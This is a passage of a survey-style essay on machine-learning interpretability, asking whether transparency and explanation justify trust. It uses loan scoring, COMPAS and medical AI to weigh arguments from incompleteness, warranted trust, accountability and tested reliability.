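# Transparency and Explanation in Machine Learning: Whether Seeing Inside a Model Justifies Trust

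## What transparency, explanation and trust mean for a machine learning model

In machine learning, people supply examples and a fitting procedure works out the rule that a computer program follows. Banks use such programs to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read tissue slides, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of the resulting rules are too large for anyone to follow, and companies keep others secret. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable artificial intelligence or XAI, look for ways to show people how such a program works or why it gave a particular result. Much of their research rests on the hope that people who can see inside a system can tell whether it deserves their trust, and can hold somebody to account when it does not.

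### How a model gets its rule

A bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its files on past borrowers record each borrower's yearly income, existing debt and number of late payments over two years, along with how the loan ended. The first three are the inputs, called *features*. A program multiplies each feature by a number, its *weight*, and adds the results to get a score.

Someone at the bank chooses the features and decides that the rule will be a sum. Nobody chooses the weights. A training procedure starts from arbitrary ones, scores the past borrowers, measures how badly the scores fit what happened, and shifts the weights in whichever direction lowers the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The finished program, weights included, is the *model*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*,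 write the general recipe in one line, for a model f with weights w, training inputs x and known outcomes y:

choose w to minimise ℓ(f_w(x), y) + ρ(w)

Here ℓ measures the gap between prediction and outcome, and ρ is a penalty that typically keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

In earlier programs such as MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, people wrote the rules. One rule was that if an organism has a certain stain and a certain shape, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. A doctor who doubted the rule could ask its author for the reasons behind it. A trained weight has no author, and the only reason for its value is that it fitted the data on past borrowers best. A person might still guess three sensible weights by hand, but the number of weights grows quickly once a model does more than add. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a model that passes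 its inputs through layers of intermediate sums, to predict law students' grades. It also had three features, but it had 941 weights.

### One refusal and four answers to it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training gave the bank the weights below and the bank lends to anyone who scores 25 or more. An applicant has an income of £30,000.

| Feature | Her value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
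| Yearly income | £30,000 | +2 per £1,000 | +60 |
| Existing debt | £8,000 | −3 per £1,000 | −24 |
| Late payments in two years | 2 | −10 each | −20 |
| **Score** | | | **16** |

A bank refuses an applicant whose score is nine points too low. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from an applicant in the same position, who wants to know why she was refused, whether the refusal was fair and what could change it. The bank could send her any of four things, but no single document would answer all three questions.

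The bank could send the applicant the full formula. She could then redo the arithmetic and catch mistakes in her data, such as three late payments entered where there were two. Such errors are more likely when a model has many inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers COMPAS, a proprietary model with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict rearrest. If clerks mistype one input in a hundred, over half the forms will contain a mistake. The formula also lets the applicant score anyone else, but it does not identify what mattered in her own case.

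For that, the bank could send the main reason, which is harder to pin down than the formula, though it sounds simpler. Debt took the most points off her score, 24 against 20 for late payments, so perhaps debt is the main reason. But if the bank compares her with a typical successful applicant, who earns £35,000, owes £5,000 and has never paid late, she loses 10 points on income, 9 on debt and 20 on late payments, which makes late payments the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different things, and a letter that names one reason will usually leave the comparison out.

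Or the bank could tell her what would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues call this a *counterfactual explanation*. It gives the feature values that led to the result and different values that would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of examples. To find a counterfactual, one keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's features instead, looking for values that give the desired result while staying close to her original ones.

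In the loan example, any one of three changes would be enough: earning £4,500 more, owing £3,000 less, or having one fewer late payment. Measured in thousands of pounds or number of payments, the smallest change is one late payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest instead dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by £9,000, debts by £4,000 and late payments by one, the three changes measure 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the rise in income becomes the smallest. The choice of measure can also produce nonsensical results. When they looked for the smallest change that would bring one student up to an average prediction in their law school model, the unscaled measure gave a grade-point average of 8.4, up from 2.7, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. After rescaling, the result was a grade-point average of 2.9 and a much better entrance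 exam score.

A counterfactual gives the applicant something to act on without requiring her to know the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It may involve something she cannot change, such as a past late payment, so she may need several counterfactuals before she finds a useful one. The advice may also fail if the bank retrains the model before she comes back. And a counterfactual can show that a feature influences the model but cannot rule that influence out. If the nearest change that wins a loan involves the applicant's race, the model treats her differently because of race, but race may still have influenced the decision even when that change doesn't involve it.

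Last, the bank could send the model's error record. Suppose it tested the model on 1,000 past borrowers whose files it had kept out of training. The model would have approved 750, of whom 50 defaulted, and refused 250, of whom 100 repaid. It would have been right about 850 of the 1,000, but 40% of the people it would have refused were good customers. The applicant can learn from this how reliable the model's refusals are in general, but not why it refused her. The record also covers only people to whom the bank once lent, so nobody knows whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

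### Fixing the terms

Researchers have never agreed on terminology. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several ideas. Ten years later, little has changed. Zhong finds that some authors consider interpretable models explainable by default, others consider explainable models interpretable by default but not the reverse, and a third group uses the two words interchangeably. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests that this loose usage helps defenders of the field, because it lets them change their position when criticized.

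*Transparency* here means only that a system's parts (its code, data, weights, rules or records) are available for inspection. Others define it more broadly. Lipton's transparency involves some understanding of the mechanism. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for models that read tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer has disclosed enough for others to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern the system. Those are reasonable things to want, but a definition that includes understanding assumes that transparency produces understanding, which is in doubt. In the narrow sense, the bank is transparent about its model when it publishes the formula, even if no customer can understand it.

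The opposite of transparency is *opacity*, where the people affected by a system or responsible for it cannot tell how or why it reached a result. The researcher Jenna Burrell has distinguished several forms of opacity. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that opacity also depends on who is looking, so a model can be opaque to a customer but clear to the engineer who built it.

An *explanation* is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced a result. The main reason and the counterfactual are explanations, but the error record, though useful, is not. *Interpretability* is harder to define. The best-known definition, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to goals that designers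 cannot fully specify. Because their definition includes a human, whether a model is interpretable depends on the person and the purpose.

They also separate *global* from *local* interpretability. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, as the loan formula does. A local explanation covers one decision, and their example is a rejected loan. The applicant's counterfactual is local, and her neighbour with a different income and no late payments would get a different one.

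The loan scorer is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train such models. The training minimizes error as usual, but it also penalizes models that are hard to read or rules out unreadable forms entirely. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much as the loan scorer does, and turns the sum into a probability.

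A simple form does not by itself make a model transparent. Lipton discusses one test of transparency, which is whether a person could work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of three features passes this test, but a sum of three thousand would not, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Even a readable weight does not describe the world. Lipton observes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

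When people can't read a model directly, they can use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces afterwards. A common type is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for one output, like the split of 10, 9 and 20 points above. The split is easy to calculate for a sum once we have chosen the comparison, but for a model with 941 interacting weights we also need a theory of how to divide responsibility among the inputs.

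### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she has been in her job for less than a year. She may well accept this because it sounds sensible, but the model has no feature for time in a job. The explanation is therefore unfaithful. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow.

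An explanation that matches a model's outputs is not necessarily faithful either. Many post-hoc methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the first, and Rudin argues that the second model can reproduce the outputs almost perfectly and still misrepresent the reasons for them. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a simple model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS computed them only from age and criminal history. How COMPAS uses race, if at all, remains unclear because its formula is secret, as Rudin and colleagues later wrote.

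Rudin goes further and says that explanations of this kind must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Her argument holds for imitations meant to stand in for the whole model, but other explanations can be incomplete without being false. For example, "With £4,500 more income you would have scored 25" is exactly true of the loan scorer, although it leaves out most of how the scorer works.

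Anyone with the formula can check this for the loan scorer, but checking it for a large network is a research problem. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

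### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

Trust is a person's attitude, while *trustworthiness* is a property of the thing trusted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties both to a "contract", some definite behaviour that the person is counting on. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it will not. Either can exist without the other, so a survey that finds customers trust a model more after reading an explanation has measured their attitude, not the model's quality. Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the model got worse. Because trust depends on the contract, the loan applicant might trust the scorer to predict defaults but not to treat her neighbourhood fairly.

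A good explanation does not always increase trust. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". A loan applicant who reads the bank's scoring formula and finds that one late payment offsets £5,000 of income may reasonably trust the bank less.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines *accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum, so it is neither an attitude nor a property of a model. The study is about European government, but writers on algorithms have since taken it up. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a court, a regulator or a financial ombudsman. Bovens speaks of consequences rather than sanctions because many ombudsmen get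 people redress without any formal power to punish.

On this definition, publishing the formula does not make the bank accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine it and the bank doesn't have to answer to anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the usual view among those who apply Bovens to algorithms, that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A forum does need information, but it need not be the weights, since the accounts Bovens has in mind include data about outcomes and procedures. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, and records *about* it, such as test results and the reasons for buying it. An ombudsman could find against the bank on records like these without looking inside the model.

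### The chain from seeing to sanction

Arguments for opening up models usually conflate transparency, explanation and trust. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford observe in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. That inference has several steps. Someone sees the parts of a system, comes to understand from them what it does, and can then judge whether the system does this well. Her judgement leads either to trust that the system deserves or to consequences for whoever runs it.

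Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. The applicant may have the formula but not know how to read it. She may understand it but have no way to judge it, because nothing in the formula shows whether deducting ten points for a late payment is fair or even accurate. Or she may correctly judge that the deduction is too large, but find that the bank doesn't have to answer to anyone. The error record is a more direct basis for trust, since a person who knows that the model was right 850 times in 1,000 has some grounds for trusting its predictions without having seen or understood how it makes them.

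## The case for interpretability: incomplete goals, warranted trust and answerability

The bank's error record shows how often its model predicted repayment correctly, but not whether the model treats applicants fairly, because the bank never measured fairness and may not know how to. One argument for interpretability starts from gaps like this. Others start from what a person needs to know before relying on a model, or from what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about.

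### Goals that nobody can fully specify

Nobody can list every situation that a semi-autonomous car must handle safely, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Engineers therefore cannot fully test whether a model meets such requirements. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that people fall back on interpretability in these cases, because if a system can explain its reasoning, they can check whether the reasoning is sound. In steps:

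1. For some tasks, people cannot fully specify what they want from a model.
2. A model can do well on everything they did specify and still fail at the rest.
3. An explanation of the model's reasoning lets people see such failures.
4. So for those tasks, people need explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers estimating a missile's location can calculate how far off they are likely to be and plan for that. The bank can do the same with its finding that 40% of the people it would have refused were good customers. That figure comes from 250 people, so it could easily be off by six percentage points either way. But the bank cannot put a margin of error on the model's unfairness until someone has said what fairness requires.

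They describe five situations in which this happens. A scientist who hopes to learn something from a model cannot write down in advance what would count as knowledge, so she asks for explanations she can turn into knowledge. Safety engineers cannot try every input to a complex system. In ethics, a lender may have an idea of fairness that is too abstract to program, or may protect the groups it thought of and miss others. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when developers optimise a clinical system to control cholesterol and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals such as privacy and accuracy may conflict, and people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other. This last situation fits the argument least well, because developers can often measure a trade-off by training several models, and an explanation of any one of them will not settle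 which to prefer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems from the need for explanation if their mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use so well that they trust the results, even if the system is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance must be exempt because it is well validated, since its failures could kill people. So they accept that enough experience can replace explanation even where lives are at stake, though they do not say how much is enough.

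They also do not show that an explanation exposes the gap. They say only that explanations are one way to make its effects visible. Lipton describes a case where this could plausibly happen. A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. A doctor who could read the model would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and would suspect a problem.

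She would suspect it because she already knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the reader does not know what to look for. The team, which included Kim, planted misleading clues in training data and produced models that verifiably relied on them. They tried three kinds of post-hoc explanation, including feature attribution. None was effective at revealing a clue that the user did not already know about, especially one hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a misleading clue in models that did not rely on one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful assessment of some post-hoc methods, based on comparing explanations of flawed and unflawed models.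 A bank that has only one model and does not know whether it is flawed cannot make that comparison.

The incompleteness argument is therefore strongest when the reader of an explanation knows the subject well enough to recognise a mistake. She also usually needs a global explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend for scientific work and for detecting bias. A doctor or an auditor can check the model this way before anyone uses it. The loan applicant would struggle to do so, because she sees one refusal and a bias may show only across many.

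### Testing whether explanations help

When Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evidence for interpretability, researchers were mostly judging it by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". The table applies the three levels to the loan scorer.

| Level | Who takes part | What researchers might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Loan officers working on real files | How many of the model's wrong refusals they catch |
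| Human-grounded | Volunteers doing a simplified task | How well they predict what the model will do |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many features the formula uses |

Application-grounded studies directly test whether an explanation serves its purpose, such as finding errors, discovering facts or reducing discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare explanation methods with the explanations people write for one another, since a method that helps loan officers less than a colleague's note has not achieved much. Such studies are expensive because they take up experts' time.

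Human-grounded studies are cheaper, and anyone can take part. In the simplest, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In *forward simulation*, they get an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output. Given the loan formula and an applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has paid late once, they should calculate 80 − 30 − 10 = 40 points and answer that the bank will lend. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and must say what would change it. For the applicant who scored 16, one fewer late payment would be a correct answer.

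Functionally grounded studies use no human participants. Instead, they measure a formal property, such as a small number of features, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. A researcher can show in this way that her method produces shorter formulas than a rival's, but that makes it more interpretable only if people understand shorter formulas better, which only a study with people can show. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that earlier human studies have validated, though they also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Proxies are also hard to compare with each other. For example, nobody can tell from the count alone whether a model with five features is easier to understand than one that compares each applicant with five typical past borrowers.

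Simplified tasks depend on real ones in the same way. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results carry over from one to the other. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either explanation. Others judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they still answered correctly 63% of the time if they had seen similar meals but only 48% if they had seen ingredients, a difference that the prediction task had not shown. Only 65 people saw explanations in the second experiment, but the team repeated both experiments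 and got the same main results.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that researchers could eventually do fewer of the expensive studies. They imagined a large grid with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. One cell might record how well a very small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) helped doctors identify young pneumonia patients. With enough cells filled in, researchers could look for features that similar tasks share, such as the user's available time or expertise, and use them to predict which method would suit a new task.

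Few papers on explainable AI report testing an explanation method on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms that suggest an evaluation with people. They found 253 candidates, of which 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. The true share is probably higher, since a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that put the share at one in five. But some of the 128 studies did little more than ask participants whether they found the system explainable.

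### Trust that would change if the model did

Many researchers want explanations so that people can decide whether to trust a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave this reason for LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. They argued that anyone who plans to act on a prediction, or to put a model into use, has to assess whether to trust it, and that understanding its reasons is important for this. A fuller version of the argument would be:

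1. People should rely on a model only as far as it is trustworthy.
2. To do so, they need evidence that would look different if the model were worse.
3. An explanation of the model's reasoning is evidence of this kind.
4. So people who rely on models need explanations.

Lipton objects that "trust" is too vague to serve as a reason for interpretability. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough test record should provide it and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling comfortable, an explanation might put people at ease without being useful to them. Trust could also mean confidence that a model will serve people's real aims when these differ from what it was trained to do. For instance, the police might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data, or for the effect of its forecasts on which neighbourhoods they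 patrol. In this sense, though, the argument from trust is the same as the incompleteness argument.

Lipton suggests that trust can also mean being comfortable handing control to the model. In this sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails only where people would fail too, nothing is lost by letting it decide. If it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep watching it.

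Jacovi and Miller avoid this vagueness by tying trust to a stated contract. They also show how an explanation could help even when the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a credit model judges half of all applicants correctly, no better than a coin toss, but is right for 45 of every 50 salaried applicants and only 5 of every 50 self-employed ones. A loan officer who learns this can rely on the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. Jacovi and Miller imagine her learning this from an explanation, but she could also learn it from a record of the model's errors for each group.

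Because Jacovi and Miller define warranted trust by its cause, even a good model can attract unwarranted trust. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, they would keep trusting it even if it got worse. From this they derive a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The same test applies to explanations. If the bank sent equally convincing letters whatever its model was doing, those letters could not warrant anyone's trust.

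According to Jacovi and Miller, even a faithful explanation warrants trust only if the user understands how the model really reasons and finds that this matches her own idea of good reasoning. A layperson who does not know how an expert should approach the problem gains nothing from seeing even a simple model. People can also base warranted trust on the word of an expert who has examined the model, or on the model's behaviour, such as its results in use or on test cases that resemble those it will face. Jacovi and Miller compare trust based on behaviour to trusting a doctor because of her long history of correct diagnoses. So explanations can warrant trust, but people may not need them to have good reason to trust a model.

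In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) discusses trust in hospitals, schools and governments. She wants well-placed trust rather than more trust, and she thinks people achieve it by tracing a specific claim to its source, checking it and asking follow-up questions. Publishing more information can make this harder, because readers face a mass of unsorted material and officials who know their words will become public may write evasively. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and openness does not reliably prevent deception.

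O'Neill adds that trust seems to have declined while openness increased. This observation only weakly supports her argument, because she says in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to trust and that people keep relying on institutions they claim to distrust. Her point about checking doesn't depend on it. An applicant given a neural network's weights could do nothing with them, but if the bank tells her that it recorded two late payments, she can compare that with her own statements.

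The argument from trust therefore concerns people who choose whether to rely on a model, such as loan officers and doctors. They need a faithful explanation, which they can check, of the behaviour they are counting on. More convincing explanations may not serve them better. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the people who judged meals for themselves reported more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, even though they gave more wrong answers with that version when the AI erred. The applicant, however, is subject to the model whether she trusts it or not if every bank uses a similar one.

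### Decisions that someone must answer for

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that rated schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure without being able to explain it.

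The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law says. On her view a right limits what powerful people and institutions may do. It has to protect an important interest, do so better than the alternatives and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument has this form:

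1. People who cannot avoid an institution have a strong interest in being able to influence its rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
2. They cannot do these things well without explanations.
3. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to them.

Vredenburgh calls the interest *informed self-advocacy*. It does not depend on computers, and her first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know or appeal a verdict he does not understand. Unlike the other two arguments, hers does not depend on whether the system is accurate. Even if IMPACT had been accurate, the teachers would still have had a complaint, because nobody gave them the means to find out or to respond.

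She thinks that people need two kinds of explanation. To influence or challenge a rule, they need a *normative* explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her credit score. The applicant may not know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, so she may not think to object that it is a poor one. No method for inspecting models could tell her this, because the employer's reasons for using the score are not in the weights.

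To plan ahead, people need a *causal* explanation of what generally leads to the result they want. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, which describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. She wants people to learn what causes outcomes such as repayment and which of those causes the rules reward. An applicant who learns only what would raise her score may raise it without becoming more able to repay.

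Someone might object that people only need evidence that an institution has wronged them, not an explanation. Kyle Behm was rejected for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. Vredenburgh answers that most people have no lawyer in the family and would not have seen what the score meant. This seems likely, though she gives no figures. It also suggests that Behm needed a lawyer at least as much as an explanation, and she accordingly includes in the right to explanation free experts and advocates, who would work much as caseworkers do when they help people with welfare claims.

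Detailed explanations are hard for most people to use, simple ones may leave out what matters, and explanations tailored to each person would be too expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that experts help people apply them. In her example, the Australian government tried to detect welfare fraud with an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. The system sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned a lot in some fortnights and little in others. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could get their notices corrected without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

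That rule is a single line of arithmetic. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests that an institution could keep the complex model for its decisions and explain them with a simpler model that imitates it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) counts her as a supporter of post-hoc explanation. This proposal is the weakest part of her argument, because she says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and an imitation can misrepresent how a model reaches its decisions, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. A defendant who suspected racial bias would be challenging the imitation rather than the model used in the decision. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes allow only rough and partly inaccurate explanations. But she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply when the stakes are high and a decision either imposes harm or concerns something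 they are entitled to.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter but find a general right to them often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor's objection is serious for accounts of what happens inside a model, but it has less force against normative explanations, which come from the people who chose the rule. Outcomes can also show that a system disadvantages a group without showing whether it made a mistake about a particular member.

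Lipton suggests that to challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation containing claims that she could show to be false, and some way to get the decision changed if she does. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a past decision from *recourse*, which means getting a better one in future. "You would have got the loan if you had owed £3,000 less" helps the applicant with recourse, but it gives her no grounds for saying that the refusal was wrong. "We recorded two late payments" would give her grounds if she had made only one late payment.

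Even for recourse, a true explanation can mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers people who fail to qualify for a public benefit for three reasons. If the agency names only one, they may fix it, apply again and be refused again, losing time and money. The paper recommends that agencies name every reason or at least say that there is more than one.

Of the three arguments, only the one from accountability makes the affected person the main recipient of an explanation. She needs to know the rule, the reasons for it and the facts the institution used about her, and she often needs an expert to help her use this information. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must widely be able to know how those in power govern them, and to challenge it, which would make the public a recipient too.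 Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation cannot get anyone's benefits restored if there is no appeals process, though such a process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

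## The argument that tested reliability can replace understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and nobody is sure why it helps. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug worked. Several philosophers argue that people can rely on an opaque model in the same way if careful tests show that its outputs are usually right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes a similar proposal for neural networks, in which experts would certify how well a network performs instead of trying to explain the network afterwards. On this view, the loan applicant's bank needs a model with a better error record more than a readable one.

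### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The drug examples come from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 against requiring all medical AI to be explainable. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can justify a bridge's design from what she knows about loads and materials, because that theory is good enough to predict how the bridge will behave. Medical theories are much less dependable. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never gain approval, although researchers usually had some theory of why they should work.

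A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where people know little about causes.

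Even defenders of explanation take this argument seriously. *Stop comparing spells*, which argues for reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more. The paper first replies that developers often haven't tried hard enough to build a good interpretable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between these two today. The hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model raises.

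London's comparison with drugs sets a high standard for testing. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random and record what happens to them. The bank only checked its model's predictions against old files. London would limit each medical model to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the model with standard care, and regular audits afterwards.

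London reads the pneumonia case differently from those who use it to argue for interpretability. He concludes that people should use a model only for the question its data can answer. Here, that question was who would die given the usual care, not who needed care. But someone first has to notice that the two questions differ. A trial might reveal the difference, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed it beforehand.

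London also limits his argument to fields where people lack causal knowledge. When a bank deducts ten points for a late payment, the applicant wants to know, in part, why the bank thinks this is a good way to treat people. Answering that doesn't require scientific discovery, as explaining how aspirin works did.

### Whether people know what they are asking for

London doubts that anyone has clearly defined interpretability, and Krishnan (2020) makes this doubt central to *Against Interpretability*. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as a short formula, amounts to interpretability. A person might want to understand a prediction, the computation that produced it or the justification for it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes Krishnan's comparison of a purely causal account to a person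 explaining an answer by describing how their neurons are firing.

One response is to define "interpretability" better. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, blame much of the confusion on treating interpretability and explainability as the same thing, and define each separately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, instead accept much of Krishnan's criticism and ask less of the methods. A doctor uses an X-ray to find a fracture, not to understand a patient's health in general. Similarly, a developer who worries that an image model detects tennis rackets by looking for a player can state that problem exactly and test whether a given method reveals it. The loan applicant can ask just as precisely whether one fewer late payment would have got her the loan, without first defining "interpretability".

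Krishnan's second argument is harder to answer. She points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its model wrongly refuses more good customers from one ethnic group than from another. If it knows its past customers' ethnicity and whether they repaid, it can compare the error rates without looking at the model's weights.

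This works when people know what to measure, but the incompleteness argument was about goals they cannot fully specify. Krishnan's point still shifts the burden of proof to anyone who asks for an interpretable model, who should be able to say what the interpretability is for and why a more direct test would not do. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

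### Believing the output of a reliable process

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call this imaginary system dose-AI and ask what could justify a doctor in believing that its doses are right. Their answer draws on *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Nico Formanek, adapts the theory to computer simulations. Its central claim is roughly:

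if a person believes p because of process m, and m is reliable, then her belief in p is justified

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. Arithmetic is a reliable process in this sense, and someone who adds two numbers correctly has a justified belief about the sum even if she knows nothing about how her brain added them.

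The doctor cannot see reliability directly, so she needs evidence for it. Durán and Formanek list four kinds:

- Developers can compare the system's solutions with known ones, and its results with experimental data.
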